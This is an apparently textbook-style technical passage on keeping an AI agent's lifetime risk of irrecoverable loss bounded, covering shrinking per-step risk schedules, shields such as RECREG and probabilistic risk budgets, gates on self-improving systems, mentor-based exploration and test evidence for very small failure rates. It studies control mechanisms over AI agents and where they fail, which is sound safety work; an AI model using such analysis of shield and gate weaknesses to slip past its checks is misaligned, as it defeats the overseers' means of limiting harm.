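Suppose the company accepts a lifetime loss probability of 1%, so ε = 0.01, and each step is a recovery attempt. The table compares four ways of setting the limit for attempt t.

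| Limit for attempt t | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Sum over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ε/(π²t²) | 0.0061 | 0.000061 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| ε/2^t | 0.005 | 0.0000098 | 7.9 × 10⁻³³ | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 0.01 |
| 0.00474/((t + 1) · ln²(t + 1)) | 0.0049 | 0.000075 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| ε/t | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | infinite |

The first schedule works because the infinite sum 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … equals π²/6. Halving the limit each time also keeps the total at 1%, but by the 1,000th attempt the limit is effectively zero. The third schedule shrinks only slightly faster than 1/t, which is just enough to keep the sum finite.

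The limits ε/t also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, because each doubling of the number of attempts adds about another 0.7%. The first two limits add up to 1.5%. A system that used its full allowance every time would have a 7% chance of loss after 1,000 attempts and 13% after a million. It would take around 10³⁰ attempts to reach 50%, so this schedule is far better than a constant limit, but it doesn't keep the lifetime risk to 1%, or to any other figure below 100%.

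A schedule can't be much more generous than this unless some limit is higher than an earlier one. If the limits never rise, each of the first 1,000 is at least as large as the 1,000th. Together they can't exceed 0.01, so the 1,000th is at most 0.00001. A company can reach that maximum only by giving the first 1,000 attempts equal limits and allowing no risk afterwards.

The server agent's restoration procedure fails with probability 0.001. This is within the schedule's limit of 6ε/(π²t²) for the first two attempts but exceeds the limit for the third, which is 0.00068. To comply at the 1,000th attempt, the company would have to reduce the failure probability to six in a billion.

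### Days or recovery attempts?

The agent causes a fault on one day in ten, so its 1,000th recovery attempt comes after about 10,000 operating days. Suppose the company compares the restoration procedure's failure probability with the current limit whenever a fault occurs. At the 1,000th attempt, the limit 6ε/(π²t²) is 6 × 10⁻¹¹ if t is the number of days, but 6 × 10⁻⁹, or 100 times looser, if t is the number of attempts.

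Both versions cap the lifetime risk at 1%. But a schedule that counts days reserves a share of the 1% for every day, even though nothing needs restoring on nine days in ten. The shares for those days go unused, so the company uses only a tenth of its allowance on average. Counting attempts avoids this waste, provided that the system can be lost only during a recovery attempt. If a fire could destroy the servers on a day with no attempt, the company would have to set aside part of the 1% for that too.

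### A shield with shrinking limits

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, applies a schedule to individual actions. It trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to avoid ever reaching an unsafe state. Learning methods usually give less weight to violations in the distant future, but the backup policy's training weights early and late violations equally.

At each step t, the system goes through the following procedure:

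1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes this action now and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If that probability is below ε_t, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses an action instead.

The test covers the whole future under the backup policy, so it rejects an action that does no immediate harm but leaves the system where the backup policy probably can't save it.

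According to their Theorem 1, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε if the backup policy's own risk from the starting state is below ε and the per-step limits add up to at most ε. They prove this by considering the last step at which the task policy acted. If it never acted, the backup policy was in control throughout, and the risk was below ε. If it last acted at step t, the risk from then on is below ε_t, and they bound the risk before t by the sum of the earlier limits.

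That last bound is incomplete because, if the backup policy acts first, no limit in the schedule covers the risk it takes before the task policy's first action.

For example, suppose the server agent takes over a system that already has a fault, and restoring it fails with probability 0.0099. With ε = 0.01 and the schedule 6ε/(π²t²), the first limit is 0.0061. The shield therefore stops the task policy from running the restoration, and the backup policy runs it instead because it has no better option. If the backup policy would make no further changes after that, its total risk from the start is 0.0099, and both conditions of the theorem hold. At the next step, the task policy makes a change with a 0.0015 risk of loss, which is just within the second limit of 0.00152. The total risk is then

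0.0099 + 0.9901 · 0.0015 ≈ 0.0114,

which exceeds 0.01.

If later task actions also come close to their limits, the total risk approaches 1.39ε on this schedule. It can approach 2ε on a schedule that reserves almost nothing for the first step. It can't exceed 2ε, because the backup policy's opening stretch has a risk below ε, and the limit on each task action also covers the backup steps that follow it.

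The company can fix this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from ε and dividing only the remainder among the steps. If the backup policy starts with no risk, the theorem holds as stated.

### How soon the shield stops the work

Suppose the server agent starts in Normal, and its backup policy keeps the servers running without changing anything. A day of ordinary work, followed by the backup policy, has a loss probability of 0.0001. With ε = 0.01 and a schedule of 6ε/(π²t²) that counts operating days, the shield allows the agent to work for seven days. On day 8 the limit falls to 0.000095, and the agent can never work again.

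By then the agent has used a total risk of only 0.07%, out of an allowance of 1%. The halving schedule would have stopped it after six days and the schedule with the logarithm after eight. If the company had divided the 1% equally over 99 days, the agent could have worked on all of them. Carrying unused risk forward would also reduce the waste.

The same thing happens in any model with finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities, because its actions have a smallest nonzero risk. Once the limit falls below that risk, the shield allows only actions after which the backup policy is certain to keep the system safe. If there are no such actions, the backup policy stays in control permanently.

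The risks are also difficult to calculate. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that danger shows up within a fixed number of steps, so that if an action's lifetime risk reaches the limit, its risk within that period does too. This is reasonable for one of their examples, a car already too close to an obstacle to stop, but it excludes risk that accumulates slowly. If the backup policy has a one-in-a-million risk of loss each day, a shield with a 30-day horizon calculates a risk of only 0.003%, although the lifetime risk is 100%.

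When the shield has to learn the probabilities from data, their guarantee requires each action to be tried in each state a number of times that grows at least as fast as 1/ε_t². If the limits fall as 1/t², this number grows at least as fast as t⁴. But by step t of a single endless run, the agent has taken only t actions, so most of the data would have to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator. Each check also has a small chance of being wrong. The overall guarantee subtracts the sum of those chances, so those chances must also shrink over time.

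### What RECREG achieved in simulation

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested RECREG in small simulated environments, including a simplified Pacman game with a required safety probability of 0.99 per episode. When the shield had the game's exact probabilities, the agent stayed safe with probability 0.997 and earned an average return of 0.995. When the shield had to estimate those probabilities from experience, the agent stayed safe with probability 0.984, but its average return fell to 0.063. A version that learned the risks directly, without a model of the game, earned an average return of 0.912 but stayed safe with probability only 0.894.

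They also tested a version with neural networks on harder tasks, using a constant limit of 0.01 per step. An episode of the video game Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. In one Seaquest task, the shield still reduced the violation rate by 86% compared with an unconstrained agent, without lowering the return. In a robot navigation task, it reduced violations by 89%, but the return fell by 62%.

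### Gates that stop accepting improvements

Shrinking limits may also stop a system from improving itself. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. Each proposal is one step, which a gate accepts or rejects. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if the proposal is unsafe, and a_n the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δ_n to have a finite sum, to limit the risk, and the a_n to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving.

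These aims conflict when safe and unsafe proposals look alike. Suppose the gate gives each proposal a score and accepts every score above a cutoff. Safe proposals score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. To let through fewer unsafe proposals, the gate has to raise the cutoff, which also excludes safe ones. If both sets of scores have normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate performs as follows:

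| Unsafe proposals accepted | Safe proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

In general, Scrivens shows that

a_n ≤ C · δ_n^β,

where C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose δ_n falls as 1/n². If the inequality holds with β = 0.75, as it does for normal distributions, a_n is at most C/n^1.5, and these values also have a finite sum. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the gate then accepts only finitely many safe changes, and improvement eventually stops. The same happens for any schedule of the form 1/n^p with p greater than 1, under a technical condition on the overlap.

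Slower schedules can avoid this result. For example, if δ_n is 1/(n · ln²n), the sum of the δ_n is finite but the sum of the a_n can be infinite, so the best gate can meet both conditions. Over a limited number of proposals, however, it still accepts very few. With a total false-acceptance budget B for N proposals, an equal share for each proposal, B/N, works best. For a million proposals, B = 1.0 and averages one standard deviation apart, Scrivens finds that a gate can accept at most about 87 safe changes. By comparison, the figure for a gate that proves changes safe is about 500,000, which corresponds to accepting half of them.

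A budget of 1.0 guarantees nothing under the union bound, because it only caps the chance of accepting an unsafe change at 100%. Lowering B to 0.01 would cap that chance at 1%, but by the same formula the gate could then accept only about 2 safe changes in a million. These caps assume the worst case, in which every proposal is unsafe. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, a budget of 1.0 caps that chance at 10%.

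Scrivens also claims that a finite sum makes the system "almost surely safe", because the infinite product of the factors 1 − δ_n is then positive. But "almost surely" means with probability 1, and a positive product only means a probability above 0. For example, if δ_n = 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, the sum is finite but the product is 1/2. The correct claim, which appears in the preprint's introduction, is that the system has a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change.

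### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. In the simplest version, somebody first verifies a set of parameters, for instance by checking that a robot keeps at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes. A Lipschitz constant L limits how far the robot's path can move per unit change in the parameters. The gate accepts only changes smaller than m/L, so the robot stays clear of obstacles on those routes. If m and L are correct, the false-acceptance rate is zero at every step, so no risk accumulates.

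A companion preprint by Scrivens, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports tests on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All eighteen gates that used learned classifiers failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average. Another, which was retrained as data came in, rejected everything after proposal 42. In a separate run, the proof-based gate accepted all 500 proposals without error.

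The comparison is less fair than it looks because the gates were tested on changes of different sizes. The learned gates were given changes with a typical size of about 0.155. The proof-based gate could accept changes only up to 0.0073 and would have rejected almost all of those, so Scrivens gave it changes about 30 times smaller. At that size, a gate that accepted every proposal would have had the same perfect record in that run.

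The proof-based gate does not contradict the mathematics either. It also accepts some proposals and rejects others, but it works with the raw parameters close to a verified point. No proposals are unsafe there, so the overlap that the impossibility result assumes does not exist.

To move beyond this small region, the system must verify a new set of parameters and start again from there. Scrivens tried this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the gate moved to a new starting point 42 times, with no violations on the safety test. A stricter test with 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that the simpler test could not detect, so the result depends heavily on what counts as safe. The Lipschitz constants were also estimates with a safety factor of five, rather than proven bounds. If each new estimate has some fixed chance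 of being too low, the risk accumulates over verifications as it does over recovery attempts.

### Why an agent that keeps exploring can't keep to the limits

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has another reason to keep taking risks, because it may be missing something better. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study "asymptotically optimal" agents, which eventually do as well as possible in every environment that a computer program could describe. The standard is low in one respect, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still count as optimal by doing as well as it can from there.

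They prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event occurs or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. The proof assumes that nothing the agent can do in its real environment would earn close to the maximum reward forever.

Suppose the agent has tried some course of action ten times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. It can't rule out an environment that has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. If that were the real environment, never trying again would be a large and permanent mistake. An agent that eventually does well in every environment therefore has to try an eleventh time, and by the same reasoning a twelfth, so it ends up trying every course of action infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability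 c each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

A schedule with a finite sum can't permit this, because its limits eventually fall below c. To keep its lifetime risk below 1, the agent has to give up asymptotic optimality or lose access to the dangerous option. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has usually lost many other abilities too. For the server agent, this outcome may be what the company wants if it only means losing write access to the backups, but the agent then can't do any job that requires that access.

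An agent that stops exploring may miss opportunities. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 at first, and either switches permanently to 1 at some unknown time or stays at 0 forever. An agent that maximises expected reward should try the second action early on. But if it still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever switch has fallen to about 1 in 103, and trying it again is no longer worth giving up the 0.5. The agent is then probably right to stop trying it, but it will never learn whether the reward would have come.

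### Asking for help

An agent can also leave exploration to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In their model there is only a finite amount to learn, so this probability goes to 0. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a simple simulation in which some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both its rather weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

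These guarantees concern reward and do not limit the lifetime probability of loss. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its own later actions may also carry risk. Even if the probability of asking for help goes to 0, the expected number of requests can be infinite, for example if the probability at step t is 1/t. If the mentor has a fixed chance of causing a loss on each request, the company would also need to limit the number of requests.

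Another option is to let the agent act and have a person block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the person can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent's work. They doubt that people always can, because some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a person has never taken them and might not recognise the danger when an agent begins one. They also describe a stricter design by Kosoy, for environments with finitely many states, in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state.

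The risk per restoration must keep falling even if a very reliable engineer helps. Suppose an engineer's restorations fail once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the server agent's own procedure. With ε = 0.01 and the schedule 6ε/(π²t²), the company could run 24 restorations within the limits, instead of 2. Making each attempt 100 times safer allows only about ten times as many attempts, because the limits shrink in proportion to 1/t².

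## Can a lifetime risk budget replace a fixed threshold?

A schedule fixes every limit in advance, so the server agent had to stop after seven days with most of its 1% allowance unused. A risk budget avoids this waste because it is part of the system's state, stored as a number b, the lifetime loss probability that the system may still incur. Each action divides b among the states it could lead to.

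A lifetime risk budget can replace a fixed threshold as a limit on the risk of loss. If a system starts with b = 0.01 and divides the budget correctly, its chance of ever being lost is at most 1%, however long it runs. But the company must issue the budget only once and count distant losses at full weight. The system also needs a safe place to stop, because useful work usually exhausts the budget.

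### Two rules for dividing the budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield around a budget of this kind. They start with the minimum achievable risk β(s), which is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. If Lost is the unsafe state, β(Lost) is 1. Everywhere else,

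β(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′).

β(s) covers the whole future, whereas the recovery probability r(s) covers a single recovery. Suppose the server agent can stop making changes in Normal, which carries no risk, but has to run the restoration in Fault. Then β is 0 in Normal and 0.001 in Fault.

When a system with budget b takes an action, it assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. The assignment has to follow two rules:

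- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is at most b.
- No state receives less than its minimum achievable risk.

For example, suppose an agent with a risk budget of b = 0.01 wants to move the customer database to new hardware. With probability 0.1, the move causes a fault so serious that even the best repair has a 4% chance of ending in loss. That branch needs a budget of at least 0.04, which uses up 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 of the original budget. The remaining 0.006 goes to the other branch, which has probability 0.9, so its budget can be as high as 0.006/0.9, or about 0.0067.

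If the fault occurs, the agent's budget rises from 1% to 4%. This doesn't break the 1% limit, because that limit applies to the risk judged before the move, when the fault had only a 10% chance of occurring.

The shield needs an estimate of β that is never too low. If it used 0.02 for the faulty branch, it would give the other branch about 0.0089, and the true total risk would be 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.012. The usual way of calculating β approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also produces an upper bound. The bound has to leave at least one permitted action in every state.

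### Why the total stays within the budget

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. The first rule makes the budget a supermartingale. Let B_n be the budget after n steps. By the second rule, B_n is 1 if the system is lost, and it is never negative. The average of B_n over all possible runs is therefore at least the proportion of runs that have ended in loss:

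P(lost by step n) ≤ E[B_n] ≤ E[B_(n−1)] ≤ … ≤ B_0 = b.

This holds for every n, so the lifetime loss probability can't exceed b either.

The score (2/3)^k for a company with k backups was also a supermartingale, but the number of backups determined its value. Here the agent chooses how to divide the budget, so it can take risks where they are most useful. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as any policy that respects the lifetime limit.

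### Budgets that only subtract

A simpler budget would deduct the risk of each action and never return any of it. It would deduct 0.4% before the database move and leave 0.6%, whether or not a fault followed. If the move went well and the next job had a 0.65% risk of loss, the agent would have to refuse the job. Under the divided budget, it would have 0.67% left and could accept. The total risk would be 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.65% = 0.985%, which is within the 1% limit. The divided budget can allow more risk after a successful move because the agent takes no further risk after repairing a fault.

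The difference is larger when bad outcomes are common. Suppose half of all upgrades cause a fault, and repairing it carries a 1% risk of loss. Each upgrade uses 0.005 of the risk budget, so a subtract-only budget of 0.01 allows two upgrades. A divided budget can assign 0.01 to both the fault and no-fault branches, so an upgrade without a fault leaves the whole budget available, and the agent can continue until the first fault. Either way, the agent completes about two upgrades on average. Returning unused risk doesn't increase the total budget, but it gives the agent more choice about when to use it.

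Some learning methods subtract from the budget the costs that occur instead of their probabilities. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes one such method, Sauté RL, which imposes an infinite penalty once the agent exceeds its budget. If a loss has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a single loss exceeds the budget, so the agent must avoid every action with any chance of loss.

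*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example of a policy that a subtract-only budget rules out. The cost limit is 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but the budget excludes it because one of the possible paths costs more than 0.5.

### What the shield achieved in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested Probabilistic Shielding on simulated tasks with known risks. In the bridge tasks, for example, the agent must cross without falling into lava, and 4% of its moves go in a random direction.

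| Task | States | Longest episode | Limit on the chance of a violation | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 steps | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 100 steps | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 250 steps | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 steps | 1% | 200,000 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 1,000 steps | 1% | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the safety limit in every task, during and after training. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, it also earned the maximum reward of 1 or close to it. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent in the bridge tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous, so it had to find a safer one. Two standard methods for learning under constraints seemed to learn the safety limit, but neither earned a good reward in all the tasks.

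The shield was given the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to probabilities learned from data. It replaces each unknown probability distribution with a set of candidates and requires the average of the new budgets to stay within b even for the worst candidate. If there is a 1% chance that at least one set omits the true distribution, a budget of 1% keeps the overall risk of loss to at most 2%. The chance of error is added only once because the system uses the same sets for its whole life.

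### A new budget every year

The training results also show how a lifetime guarantee can be lost. The limit applies to each episode separately, so every episode starts with a full budget. Training in the Pacman task took at least 500 episodes. If each had used its full 1%, the chance of at least one violation would have been over 99%. A violation does no harm in a simulator, but it would in a real deployment.

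Suppose the company gives its server agent a new 1% budget every January. The agent can then take a 1% risk each year, and after a century the chance of loss can be as high as 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. More frequent budgets are worse:

| New 1% budget | Highest possible risk after 1 year | Highest possible risk after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1% | 1% |
| every year | 1% | 63% |
| every month | 11% | over 99.99% |
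| every day | 97% | over 99.99% |

A fixed threshold is like the last row, because it offers the same allowance again at every step.

### Re-planning without a new budget

A model predictive controller computes a plan for the steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then computes a new plan from the state it observes. If every plan had its own 1% risk allowance, the risk would add up just as quickly as with daily budgets.

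Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, limit the risk over a whole mission instead. Their mission-wide probability of safety is the probability that the system stays within a permitted region at every one of N steps. Control engineers more often use stage-wise limits, which apply to each step separately. To guarantee a mission-wide probability S with equal stage-wise limits, each limit has to be at least

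(N − 1 + S)/N.

A 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps requires a 99.999% chance at each step. Wang and Gros regard this as too cautious because it doesn't account for how violations at different times are related. A single disturbance may push the system outside the region for several steps in a row, and the formula counts each step as a separate risk.

They show that if a plan's mission-wide probability of safety starts at S or higher, the remaining probability of safety averages at least S at every later step, counting failed missions as zero. This is the averaging rule for budgets, stated in terms of safety instead of risk. In the database example, the remaining probability of safety is 96% on one branch and 99.33% on the other, and the weighted average is 99%.

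A controller can re-plan without losing this guarantee. At step k, it first works out how likely the old plan is to finish the mission safely from the present state. The new plan must achieve at least f_k times that probability, where f_k is a chosen factor of at most 1. If the first plan had probability S_0, the whole mission is safe with probability at least

S_0 · f_1 · f_2 · … · f_(N−1).

When every factor equals 1, re-planning doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the controller can always keep the old plan if it finds nothing better.

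Wang and Gros simulated an 11-step mission in which random disturbances push an object off course. They set S_0 to 0.98 and every factor to 0.99, which guarantees at least an 88.63% chance of success. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. The success rate exceeded the guarantee because each plan had to withstand a large sample of random disturbances, which made it more cautious than necessary.

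A factor of 0.99 at each re-planning is a per-step allowance. After 100 re-plannings, the guarantee falls to about 36%. For indefinite operation, the factors have to equal 1 or approach it quickly enough, just as the limits in a schedule have to shrink.

Finding the best policy under a mission-wide limit is harder than checking a given plan. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) gives an exact solution by adding a variable to the system's state, but that variable is itself a function, which makes the calculation very demanding. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds only a yes-or-no variable that records whether the system has stayed safe so far. The best policy may then be to choose randomly between two fixed policies, once at the start.

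Choosing randomly between policies can satisfy a 1% limit in a way that a customer might not accept. Suppose a cautious policy has a 0.1% risk of loss and a fast one has a 5% risk. A supplier could assign the fast policy to each customer with probability 0.18, for an average risk of just under 1%. But the customers who get the fast policy face a 5% risk. Schmid and colleagues call some optimal policies "controversial", because when every safe action is expensive, the best policy may choose actions that will probably violate the safety limit. A company that wants to protect each customer equally would have to forbid such random choices.

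### Discounting hides distant losses

Many learning methods discount future costs, which means that a cost t steps from now counts for only γ^t of its full amount, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a loss costs 1, and the server agent has its usual daily loss probability of h = 0.0001. With γ = 0.99 per operating day, the expected discounted loss is

h / (1 − γ(1 − h)) = 0.0001 / 0.010099 ≈ 0.0099.

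The agent therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.01, even though it is certain to be lost eventually. A loss after one year gets less than 3% of the weight of an immediate loss, and a loss after ten years gets almost none. Discounting has the same effect here as assuming a 1% chance of retirement every day.

Discounting lets the unspent budget grow. After a day without a loss, a discounted budget b becomes

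(b − h) / (γ(1 − h)).

If b is 0.01, the new budget is about 0.010001. The day's work uses up slightly less than the discounting adds, so the budget never runs out.

A discounted limit still bounds the chance of loss in the near future. If the expected discounted loss is at most 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the chance of loss is at most 2.7% within the first 100 days and at most 39% within a year. Over periods longer than about 460 days, the limit does not constrain the chance of loss at all.

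ProSh, the method that Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli propose, uses a discounted budget. It needs no model of the surroundings and instead learns to estimate the lowest discounted cost achievable after each action. If the agent's proposed actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes them with the action that has the lowest estimated cost. The expected discounted cost is then at most

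initial budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the largest error in the learned estimates.

With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ, so an error of 0.0001 adds 0.02, twice a budget of 0.01. A higher discount factor would give distant losses more weight, but it would also make the extra term larger. At γ = 0.9999, the server agent's expected discounted loss is about 0.5, a much clearer warning, but the extra term is 20,000Δ. ProSh also starts every episode with a new budget, so its guarantee would not limit the lifetime risk of irrecoverable loss even if its estimates were perfect.

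ProSh may still work well for the costs it was tested on. In six simulated robot tasks, agents incurred costs for breaking a speed limit, leaving a marked area or entering a hazard. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout the two speed tasks, and after a short initial period in the two tasks that required driving in circles. In the remaining two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, only a version of Sauté RL was fully safe, and it earned very little reward.

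A limit on long-run average cost avoids discounting, and Yu and colleagues point out that a limit on discounted cost need not limit this average. If the cost is 1 only on the day of the loss, the long-run average is zero even when loss is certain. If the cost is also 1 on every later day, the expected average equals the lifetime probability of loss, which is the right quantity. But their learning algorithm assumes that the agent can move back and forth between all the states that matter in the long run. A system with an inescapable lost state meets this assumption only if every policy eventually leads to loss, so the algorithm can't help an agent avoid loss.

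### When the budget runs out

With an undiscounted budget of 0.01, each safe working day changes the server agent's budget from b to (b − 0.0001)/0.9999. After 100 working days, about 0.00005 is left, which is too little for another day. From then on, the shield allows the agent only to leave the servers as they are.

No other way of dividing the budget would allow more work on average. The lifetime loss probability equals 0.0001 times the average number of working days, so a 1% limit allows an average of at most 100 working days. For example, the company could hold a lottery in which the agent works indefinitely with probability 1% and otherwise never starts. This would also give a lifetime loss probability of 1% and an average of 100 working days, because an agent that never stops lasts 10,000 days on average.

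The number of days the budget lasts is inversely proportional to the daily risk. If the daily risk fell to one in a million, the same budget would last about 10,000 days. The schedule 6ε/(π²t²) from the previous section would allow only 77 days at that risk.

This assumes that leaving the servers alone carries no risk. Suppose instead that each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fire destroys them, whatever the agent does. The minimum achievable risk β is then 1 in every state, because a fire will happen eventually. A budget of 0.01 would break the second rule on the first day, before the agent had done anything. So the stopping state has to exist from the start, and the system must be able to reach it with high enough probability. In a finite model, the stopping state has to belong to an absorbing set of good states.

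Control engineers face the same obstacle. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, a system has no chance of staying within its safe region forever, and that this is one reason limits on the risk at each stage are popular for systems that run indefinitely. A limit on risk across the whole mission makes sense in their work because the mission ends.

Even if the servers keep running, a company could set an end point for the agent by switching it off and counting only the losses that the agent causes. A fire next year would then fall outside the budget, and the company would have to account for it separately. The agent should also stop in a home state, because otherwise it could stay within its budget by waiting in Fault forever.

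A wrong model can make the budget run out early. Suppose the database move has gone well and the agent has a risk budget of 0.67% left. It then discovers a fault that the model didn't include, and the best repair has a 4% risk of loss. When no action fits the remaining budget, as here, ProSh takes the one with the lowest estimated risk and assigns it all of that budget.

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, discuss a similar problem for controllers whose system has drifted so far that no plan meets the original limits. Some existing methods then plan from the predicted state instead of the observed one, which formally preserves the original guarantee. Fiacchini and colleagues compare this to driving on with a flat tyre because a puncture was unlikely when the journey began. Their controller plans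 from the observed state and enlarges the permitted region only as much as needed for a plan to exist. They prove that, on average, the need to enlarge the region fades over time.

Enlarging the region is reasonable if the system can return to it later, but enlarging it can't undo an irrecoverable loss. The agent should still choose the lowest-risk repair if waiting would be worse, but the company has to record the remaining 4% risk and can't count it as part of the original 1%. The budget accounted in advance for the 10% chance that the first database move would lead to a 4% risk, but it included nothing for the second fault, so the 1% guarantee was never valid for this system.

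## What evidence could support such small probabilities?

Schedules and risk budgets work only if somebody knows how likely each step is to end in irrecoverable loss. Keeping the chance of loss over a million steps to 1% requires a probability of about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, per step. Testing can rarely establish a figure that low. For a system with no end date, even a perfect test record is not enough without some other reason to believe that loss is impossible or that the risk will keep falling.

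### How many trials would it take?

If a system's loss probability per trial is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a loss is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly exp(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three": after n trials without a loss, they can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. To claim that p is below 10⁻⁸, they need about 300 million trials without a loss, or about 470 million if one loss occurs.

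The server agent makes about 36 recovery attempts a year, so 300 million attempts would take it more than eight million years. If a trial is a single action and the agent acts once a minute, the test would take 570 years. A thousand copies running in parallel could finish in about seven months, if they fail independently and the test conditions match real ones.

Showing that the probability of loss over a lifetime of N steps is at most ε requires about 3N/ε loss-free trials. That is 3/ε lifetimes, or 300 lifetimes for a limit of 1%. If the system has no end date, N is infinite and no number of trials is enough.

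Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the fatality rate for American drivers at about one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does at least as well, a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. About 69 million would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target of 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile.

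### Ultra-high dependability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether any evidence could support such figures for complex software. Their examples included the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for airliners and a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. They concluded that nobody had a way to show that a system met such requirements until it had been in use for a long time.

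Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. A fix may also introduce a new fault.

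A developer's track record gives only modest support. If all n products of a development method have met the requirement, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Proofs can provide stronger evidence, but they may contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings. The verifier-based gates in the section on shrinking limits have the same weakness.

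In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the argument after nearly 20 years. Faster computers had made it feasible to run far more tests on simulators, but it was now in doubt whether the simulator and the program that judges the results could be trusted. For example, a company could simulate 300 million restorations by the server agent, but it would learn nothing about corrupt saved copies if the simulator assumed that every copy was sound. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

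### Predicting the future from a clean record

A company may care less about the exact loss probability p than about its chance of getting through the next m steps without a loss. It can calculate that chance using Bayesian statistics, but it has to start with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value of p was before the test.

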